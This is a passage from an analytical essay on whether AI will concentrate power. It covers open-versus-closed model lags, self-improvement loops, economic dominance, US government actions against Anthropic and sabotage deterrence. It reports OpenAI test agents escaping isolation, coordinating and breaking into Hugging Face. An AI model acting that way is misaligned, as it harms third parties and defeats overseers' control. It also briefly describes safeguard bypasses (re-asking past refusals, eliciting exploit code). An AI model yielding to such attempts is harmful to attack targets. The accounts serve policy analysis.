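Hardware is the part of AI that most resembles a battleship. A few companies dominate chipmaking and cloud computing, as the figures from Stead and Hobbs showed, but they depend on each other. Nvidia designs chips and relies on TSMC to make them, and TSMC does most of its advanced manufacturing in Taiwan. The US government has authority over Nvidia and the cloud companies, but it would need Taiwan's cooperation.

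Cheap AI may also help ordinary people less than cheap rifles did. Each person can fire only one rifle, so cheap rifles favour the side with more people. Running more copies of an AI system takes more chips, not more people. Suppose a government has a million chips and a citizens' group has a thousand. If better software lets every chip do three times as much work, both sides gain, but the government can still do a thousand times as much as the group. The group benefits most in tasks where a little AI is enough, such as understanding a long bill, and much less in contests that the side with more AI wins.

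Better software may even widen the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that improved methods for the main early stage of training have multiplied the effectiveness of computing power by 2.5 each year for the largest models, but by only 1.5 for small ones. If this continued for three years, the largest developers would gain 4.6 times as much as small ones.

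### How far the open models trail

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Others keep the weights private and sell access. The gap between these open-weight and closed models is the best available measure of how long a lead in AI lasts.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. In October 2025 it had put the gap at three months, or about 7 points, so the open models were not catching up on this measure.

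A lag in months can make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. But three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The closed frontier had moved on by about as much as it had between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction using another index. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, when the best closed model scored 60.

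The lag also depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI warned that the results might not apply to other abilities, and said they could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

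Later tests suggest the open models did not match them quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested the newer Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, using its own tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3. A trend is hard to establish because the tests differ, but none suggests a lag of several years.

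A model that is half a year old is good enough for many purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models so profitable. An older model is less useful against an opponent who has the newest one, such as when one side is attacking a network that the other is defending.

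The lead in AI changes often. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led with GPT-5 in August 2025, then Google took the lead in November, OpenAI in December, Google in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March. Some margins were tiny. OpenAI's December model scored 153.7 against 153.5 for Google's, and each score is uncertain by several points. This turnover is good evidence that no company had a secure lead in that period, but not that power was dispersing globally, because both companies are American.

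The strongest open models also come from a few companies, all Chinese, which could stop publishing their weights. Alibaba published the weights of a leading model in July 2025, but in March 2026 it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. If the Chinese government told the other developers to do the same, the public would keep the models it had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind the best models every month.

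### Prices and early access

The price of a given ability falls fast. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both an open model and an older closed model could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. These are advertised prices for tasks that were easy for both models, and DeepSeek's model did much worse on the long simulated attack. GLM-5.2, which was better at such attacks, cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for the closed model it matched. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best AI from a year or less earlier.

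Such comparisons leave out models that a developer has not released. Closed developers can use a model themselves, offer it to a few customers or withhold some of its functions. Epoch AI's May table, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased. If a company uses each new model for three months before selling it, an outsider who is four months behind the public release is seven months behind the company. AISI sees some value in a delay, because defenders with access to the best closed systems can use the time to fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good open models. The same delay would also help a government that wanted to use the best systems against its own citizens.

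### What a four-month lag is worth

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. If a follower is always *L* months behind and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of four months, the leader is twice as capable. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 16 times as capable with the same lag.

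This calculation explains much of the disagreement about whether AI will concentrate power. Both sides can agree that the gap today is about four months. People who expect steady progress think the gap is small and that competitors will keep closing it, while people who expect AI to speed up its own development think it could suddenly become decisive.

The factor of 16 depends on the lag staying at four months when progress speeds up. This is plausible if the follower mostly copies the leader, and needs that long to work out what the leader did and train a similar model. But if the follower has its own AI researchers, they may speed up its work too. If it always stays one doubling behind, the lag shrinks to one month when capability doubles monthly, and the leader stays only twice as capable.

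A burst of progress may also end. Suppose capability normally doubles every four months, but the leader finds a way to double it every month for six months, after which progress returns to normal. Suppose also that the follower goes through the same burst four months later.

| Months since the leader's burst began | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
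| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 6 times |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 times |
| 6 | 64 | 4 | 16 times |
| 8 | 91 | 16 | 6 times |
| 10 | 128 | 64 | 2 times |

The leader's advantage is large for only a few months. To benefit for longer, the leader would have to use it to gain something the follower couldn't copy, such as control of the chip supply or of a government.

It is also unclear how much power a factor of 16 would give the leader. Researchers can measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, but a system that can do tasks 16 times as long doesn't necessarily give its owner 16 times the power. The advantage might make no difference in a dispute the leader would have won anyway, or it might be enough to break into every important computer network in a rival country. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power during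 an acceleration, but they do not model this.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Whether capability could start doubling every month depends largely on how much AI contributes to AI research. Better AI helps researchers find better training methods, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this loop would be strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

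The loop has three parts. First, better training methods raise capability. On past trends, a 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. Second, more research effort improves efficiency. Effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. Third, higher capability increases research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 6.5 points must increase effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point.

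There is almost no direct evidence on the last part, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have produced about a ninefold gain.

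Even 9% is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity, and faster engineers don't speed up research as a whole to the same extent. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would work out to only about 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points multiplied productivity by 1.6 and the last 4 multiplied it by 2.5. The total gain would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be 26% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is decent evidence that the loop was, on average, too weak to sustain acceleration over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the last few months.

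AI companies' own measures of how much AI helps their research have all risen. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power that it used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The companies chose what to publish, and they benefit if investors think their AI is improving itself. Merging more code also doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. OpenAI's figure is more persuasive in one respect, because a company wouldn't normally give so much more computing power to something it found useless, but the share could still be small if it started out tiny.

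Uneven progress could stop the loop from speeding up. Suppose training a model has two steps, each of which costs 50. If AI makes one step free but can't improve the other, the total cost falls from 100 to 50 and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. AI may also get much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at persuading a parliament or running a war. A lead only in checkable tasks would be less useful for seizing power.

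Computing power may be the most important limit. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than training the models it released. If AI researchers produced ideas much faster than the company could test them, progress would soon depend on chips again. This would make a sudden runaway lead less likely but favour the companies that already own the most chips.

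Outsiders might not notice a change in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and that rapid progress can also happen without self-amplification. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) an 8% chance, that effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. If capability also doubled three times as fast, a four-month lag would mean an eightfold gap in capability.

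### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A lead in AI might also make one country much richer than all the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this could happen without a war. At present, if two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output. Growth would then get faster as an economy got bigger, and the biggest economy would pull away.

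Forethought uses the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly growth depends on size. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.001. They would initially grow at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
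| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation would make the larger country's output infinite in the following year, so it can't describe the whole path. When growth ran into physical limits, the smaller country would begin to catch up. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade grow together as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. The US share alone would be about 73% if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's. Forethought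 thinks something like this is plausible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

No country can make everything it needs, but Forethought argues that the leader could accept a temporary loss of output. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third, the leader's share of world output would not change. However, the losses might not be equal, because a country whose lead rested on AI would suffer badly without Taiwanese chips or the Dutch machines used to make them. The countries supplying these could therefore demand a lot in return.

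Forethought itself finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can imitate the leader's products, hire away its staff, steal its secrets or train their own models on the output of its models. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. Their AI could, for example, show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies for years.

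On this account, one country could dominate the world economy only if its government first had firm control over its own companies, since without that control it would probably lose its lead. Forethought suggests this might happen if a small group that had seized power used obedient AI to block the companies' sales, or if a group of allies extended today's restrictions on chip exports to keep AI from authoritarian rivals.

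A leader that got far ahead might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system, others could copy its technology later but would have far fewer resources to use it on. This is much more speculative than the rest of the argument, and rivals would have strong reasons to object before it happened.

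A single company would find all this harder. In Forethought's example, a company with $1 trillion of factories and robots doubles them every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. But Forethought had earlier estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AI matches people at most work. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later decided that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already greatly improved itself. The company would also need the government not to intervene while it built an industrial base larger than any country's.

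Even a country with 99% of the world's output might not be able to make other countries obey. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet American pressure has not made it give up its nuclear weapons. Forethought deliberately leaves military force out of its argument, so the argument is better evidence about future wealth than about future power.

### When cheap AI leads to calls for control

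Orwell thought a cheap bomb would weaken the state, but cheap and dangerous AI could strengthen it if people became frightened enough to want the state to control AI. There is already evidence of the danger. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had found ways to attack users of the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish fixes to their code before users receive the update, and the model used these fixes to work out how to exploit the flaws in six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

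Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI got round DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions biological as well as cyber capabilities among the risks. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reports that the spread of such models could make it harder for regulators to respond.

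After a serious attack, the public might accept controls it would normally resist, such as licences for large computers or inspections of what people run on them. The wide spread of AI would then have made power more centralised. So far this is mostly a prediction. AISI has responded to the shrinking cyber lag by recommending better security and more research on safeguards, and it also stresses the benefits of open models, such as privacy and independence from the company that made them.

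The controls might also fail. The US government can't order Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM, to keep its weights private, and finding every copy already in circulation would mean searching private computers. It would be easier to control chips, since few companies make them, or to reach an agreement with China. If both governments came to believe that open-weight AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they might cooperate to stop its spread, as Coe thinks the US and the Soviet Union did with those weapons.

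## What governments did when AI looked like a security threat

In 2023 Schubert predicted that if the US government came to see AI progress as a security threat, "the true power structure would reveal itself". Several government actions by the end of 2026 help test this prediction. The government had ordered a company to restrict its two newest models, tried to make the same company drop its conditions on military use, and asked six companies to accept outside audits after one of them lost control of its AI agents.

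The prediction is conditional, so an event tests it only if officials really thought AI was dangerous. It also matters what they wanted and whether they got it, because a government can take dramatic action and still fail.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a government letter. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

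The letter was an export control directive, and the government cited national security authorities as its legal basis. Export controls mostly restrict what companies can send abroad, but American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

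The letter gave no details of the security concern. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. If this is right, the order denied attackers very little that they couldn't get from other models.

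The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in making the order look groundless. The government may also have acted reasonably on what turned out to be a false alarm. Officials had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model unusually good at hacking, and they may not have had time to find out how serious the problem was.

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, lend staff to help test them, report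 serious misuse quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic presented these promises as strengthening an existing partnership, and did not say that the government had demanded them in return for lifting the order.

The government's order to Anthropic is close to an ideal test of whether a government already had the power it used. Anthropic's leaders said publicly that the model was safe enough to sell and that the order was neither transparent nor fair, but they complied the same day. Congress didn't have to pass a new law, and no agency had to hire inspectors first. Someone who had watched AI companies release whatever they liked in ordinary times would have badly overestimated how long a company could keep selling a model against the government's wishes.

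The order is also evidence about power between countries. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and users around the world lost access because the US government sent a letter that their own governments had no part in.

However, the order covered access to only two models. It didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one, and an American order to Anthropic has no effect on who can use Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also chose to comply and negotiate, which is weak evidence that the order would have survived a challenge in court.

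Schubert expected weaker actors to try to prevent such interventions, as Anthropic had done. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It had the US government, Britain's AISI and private groups spend thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and it worked closely with officials on the approach behind an executive order on AI security issued on 2 June. These efforts didn't prevent the directive ten days later, but they may help explain why the government lifted it so soon.

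In the launch game's terms, Anthropic misjudged the government it faced. It has since adjusted further. If officials see every powerful model before its release and can object in private, they may issue few public orders for observers to count, however strong the government is.

### A supplier that refused

A few months earlier, the government had been trying to get more use out of Anthropic's AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts of the dispute, most of which neither side contests.

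American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do or enforce the terms by technical means.

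In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that a similar term go into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

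The best argument for the government is that a private supplier should not decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute argued in a brief to the appeals court that such decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. But this is mainly an argument for buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

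On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei to accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and shut it out of government work. Although that label would mark Anthropic as a danger to national security, Hegseth also warned that the department might treat the company as essential and force it to supply Claude without the limits. The department would do this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

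Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving departments such as the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the next day the nuclear regulator turned down a request to use it, and within a week the Treasury had removed it.

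But the government was less united than this suggests. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, after Anthropic had briefed officials on an earlier Mythos model that was good at finding software flaws, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. The military also relied on Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic could hold out partly because some of the government still wanted its models.

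Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the only one of his threats that could have given him what he originally wanted. It is unclear whether the law would have let him force a company to sell AI on terms it rejected.

### Retaliation or procurement

Hegseth had signed two designation letters on the same day. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the letters relied on different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

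In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government had backed away from this claim by the time of the ruling, because the company has no access to a model once the department has deployed it. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, largely because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company, and that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting.

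On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so a company manipulates its model by training it to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his view that officials could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

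Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law, it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor whose conditions the secretary disfavoured would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

Much of the conflict between the rulings comes from the different wording of the two laws, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found that Anthropic had no bad motive. But the courts also disagree about why the government acted. Lin pointed out that officials had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance", considered declaring it essential days before calling it a threat, and kept negotiating with it afterwards. She did not think people who feared sabotage would behave this way. Katsas thought the department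 had simply excluded a supplier that refused an essential term. He noted that the department had never punished Anthropic during its years of advocacy for AI safety, and had continued to seek a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

Both courts could be partly right, because Lin was also judging the president's ban and the boycott, which went far beyond what the department needed to do to stop using Claude. Their rulings on the designations themselves are much harder to reconcile, because one man signed the designations on the same day after the same dispute.

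OpenAI's Pentagon contracts offer some support for Lin's view. OpenAI says they also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted those limits from OpenAI, the limits alone don't explain how it treated Anthropic. But the two companies' contracts may differ in other ways that matter, such as who decides whether a particular use is forbidden.

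The government needed to win only one of the cases to keep Claude out of work on defence contracts, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. Unlike Truman when he seized the steel mills, Hegseth could rely on an act of Congress. A war also helped him. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It did not want judges managing how the department got its AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

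If the September ruling stands, it could affect companies that never go to court. National Law Review points out that a software company might now count as a supply chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Suppliers who know this may drop conditions the government dislikes before anyone threatens them, which is an example of the rule of anticipated reactions.

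On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation remained in force while the request was pending.

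The department wanted to use Claude without conditions, and so far it has not been able to. In November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities or for anything else Anthropic refused to allow. He still called the company a supply chain risk, saying its terms ruled out things the department needed to do. Anthropic had told the court that giving up its limits would erode its founding purpose. If so, Anthropic had more to lose by complying than by defying the threat.

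Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even so, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government can still do a company like this a lot of harm. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the military and sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so if they had obeyed Hegseth's original order, Anthropic might have lost most of the computers it runs on. Anthropic could not have prevented this alone and depended on Lin's court, which had blocked the boycott since the spring.

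### After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the incident (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The break-in was more alarming than what had prompted the June order, a report by Amazon's researchers showing that a person could get a model to help with a fairly routine task.

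Yet as far as the public record shows, the federal government did not order OpenAI to stop anything. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and a senator opened an investigation. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

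Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. The order does require officials to draft a new legal definition, which could change what existing laws cover only if Congress adopts it.

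A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members would include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The choice of Clayton suggests that the White House saw AI at least partly as a security matter.

The force's first public results were modest. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for stopping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to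 have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the White House statement did not mention a penalty for missing a deadline.

One possible reason the government was so much gentler than in June is that it did not think the danger was serious. At the December meeting, officials repeated their assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment did not concern runaway agents, but it suggests that the White House wasn't alarmed.

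The government may also have lacked a convenient law. In June it could treat access by foreigners as an export, but it is less clear that any existing law lets a president order a company to stop training or testing a model inside the United States. Congress would have had to pass a new one. If this was the obstacle, the executive had less latent power over training than over sales.

The government may instead have been unwilling to act for ideological reasons. Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI. Company resistance is a less convincing explanation, since the leading companies were asking for rules. Anthropic wanted "strong regulation" for all leading developers equally, and OpenAI supported federal testing of advanced models. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI also told California's governor in October it would support mandatory annual audits and effective shutdown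 controls. The companies may have hoped to shape rules they thought were coming anyway, or to burden smaller rivals, but neither motive would have prevented the government from acting.

California took a harder line than Washington. Its attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November. OpenAI called the suit unfair.

Some companies also held back without a government order. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. Amodei called this a major concession in a race where the leading American companies are only months apart. He said the company needed more time to protect its models from theft and make them safer, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic could have had these reasons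 even if it had nothing to fear from Washington. Without internal documents that mention the government's likely reaction, the delay is weak evidence for Schubert's argument about hidden government influence.

### Chips, talks and threats of sabotage

Schubert also thinks the strongest states can restrict what others do. American controls on AI chips are the clearest attempt to do this. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced chips without a licence. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC in Taiwan has to follow them.

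Nvidia designed chips to fit US export limits so that it could keep selling to China. The first, the H800, was a version of its best chip with slower connections to other chips. After the government tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well. In July it said it would allow sales again, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Nvidia followed the rules at each stage while looking for the most it could sell under them. Anticipating a government's reaction can help a company get round the purpose of a policy as well as comply with it.

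The controls probably slowed Chinese developers down, but the best Chinese open-weight models were still only months behind the American frontier in 2026. The United States can deny China a great deal, but it has to consider how China would retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the following month each country suspended some of its newest trade restrictions for a year.

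The two governments have since started to talk. In September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At a conference in November, Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security work, advised American officials to consider what information they could expect "in return for what you are sharing". A dialogue in which each government worries about what it will give away is more consistent with two dominant powers than with one.

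In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the much bolder prediction that, in such a world, a state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project rather than risk being at its mercy. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the computers used for training, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. Each side would know this and hold back from seeking dominance. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

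The argument resembles Schubert's. A government that feels threatened will act, and weaker actors hold back because they know this. But sabotage can be worth attempting even when its chance of success is too low to deter anyone.

Suppose that if the leading state achieved dominance, it would gain 100 and its rival would lose 100. The leader has to spend 30 on the project. The rival would lose 20 by attempting sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, and the attempt would succeed with probability *q*. Sabotage reduces the rival's expected loss from the leader's dominance by 100*q*, so the rival will attempt it whenever *q* is above 0.2. If the leader expects sabotage, it would still gain 100(1 − *q*) − 30 on average by going ahead, which is positive whenever *q* is below 0.7. If *q* is between 0.2 and 0.7, the leader goes ahead and the rival attacks, so deterrence fails even though the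 threat of sabotage is credible.

The rival also has to notice the project in time. If it has an 80% chance of noticing and its sabotage then has an 80% chance of working, the overall chance of successful sabotage is 64%. The leader in the example would still go ahead at those odds.

Critics have focused on these weaknesses. Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states can't see each other's progress clearly and can't be confident that an attack would stop it. An AI project has no equivalent of a missile launch, and a copy of the model's weights may survive the destruction of the computers that trained it. RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) also questioned the nuclear analogy. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but in the AI version it has to strike first, based on a guess about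 what its rival will soon be able to do.

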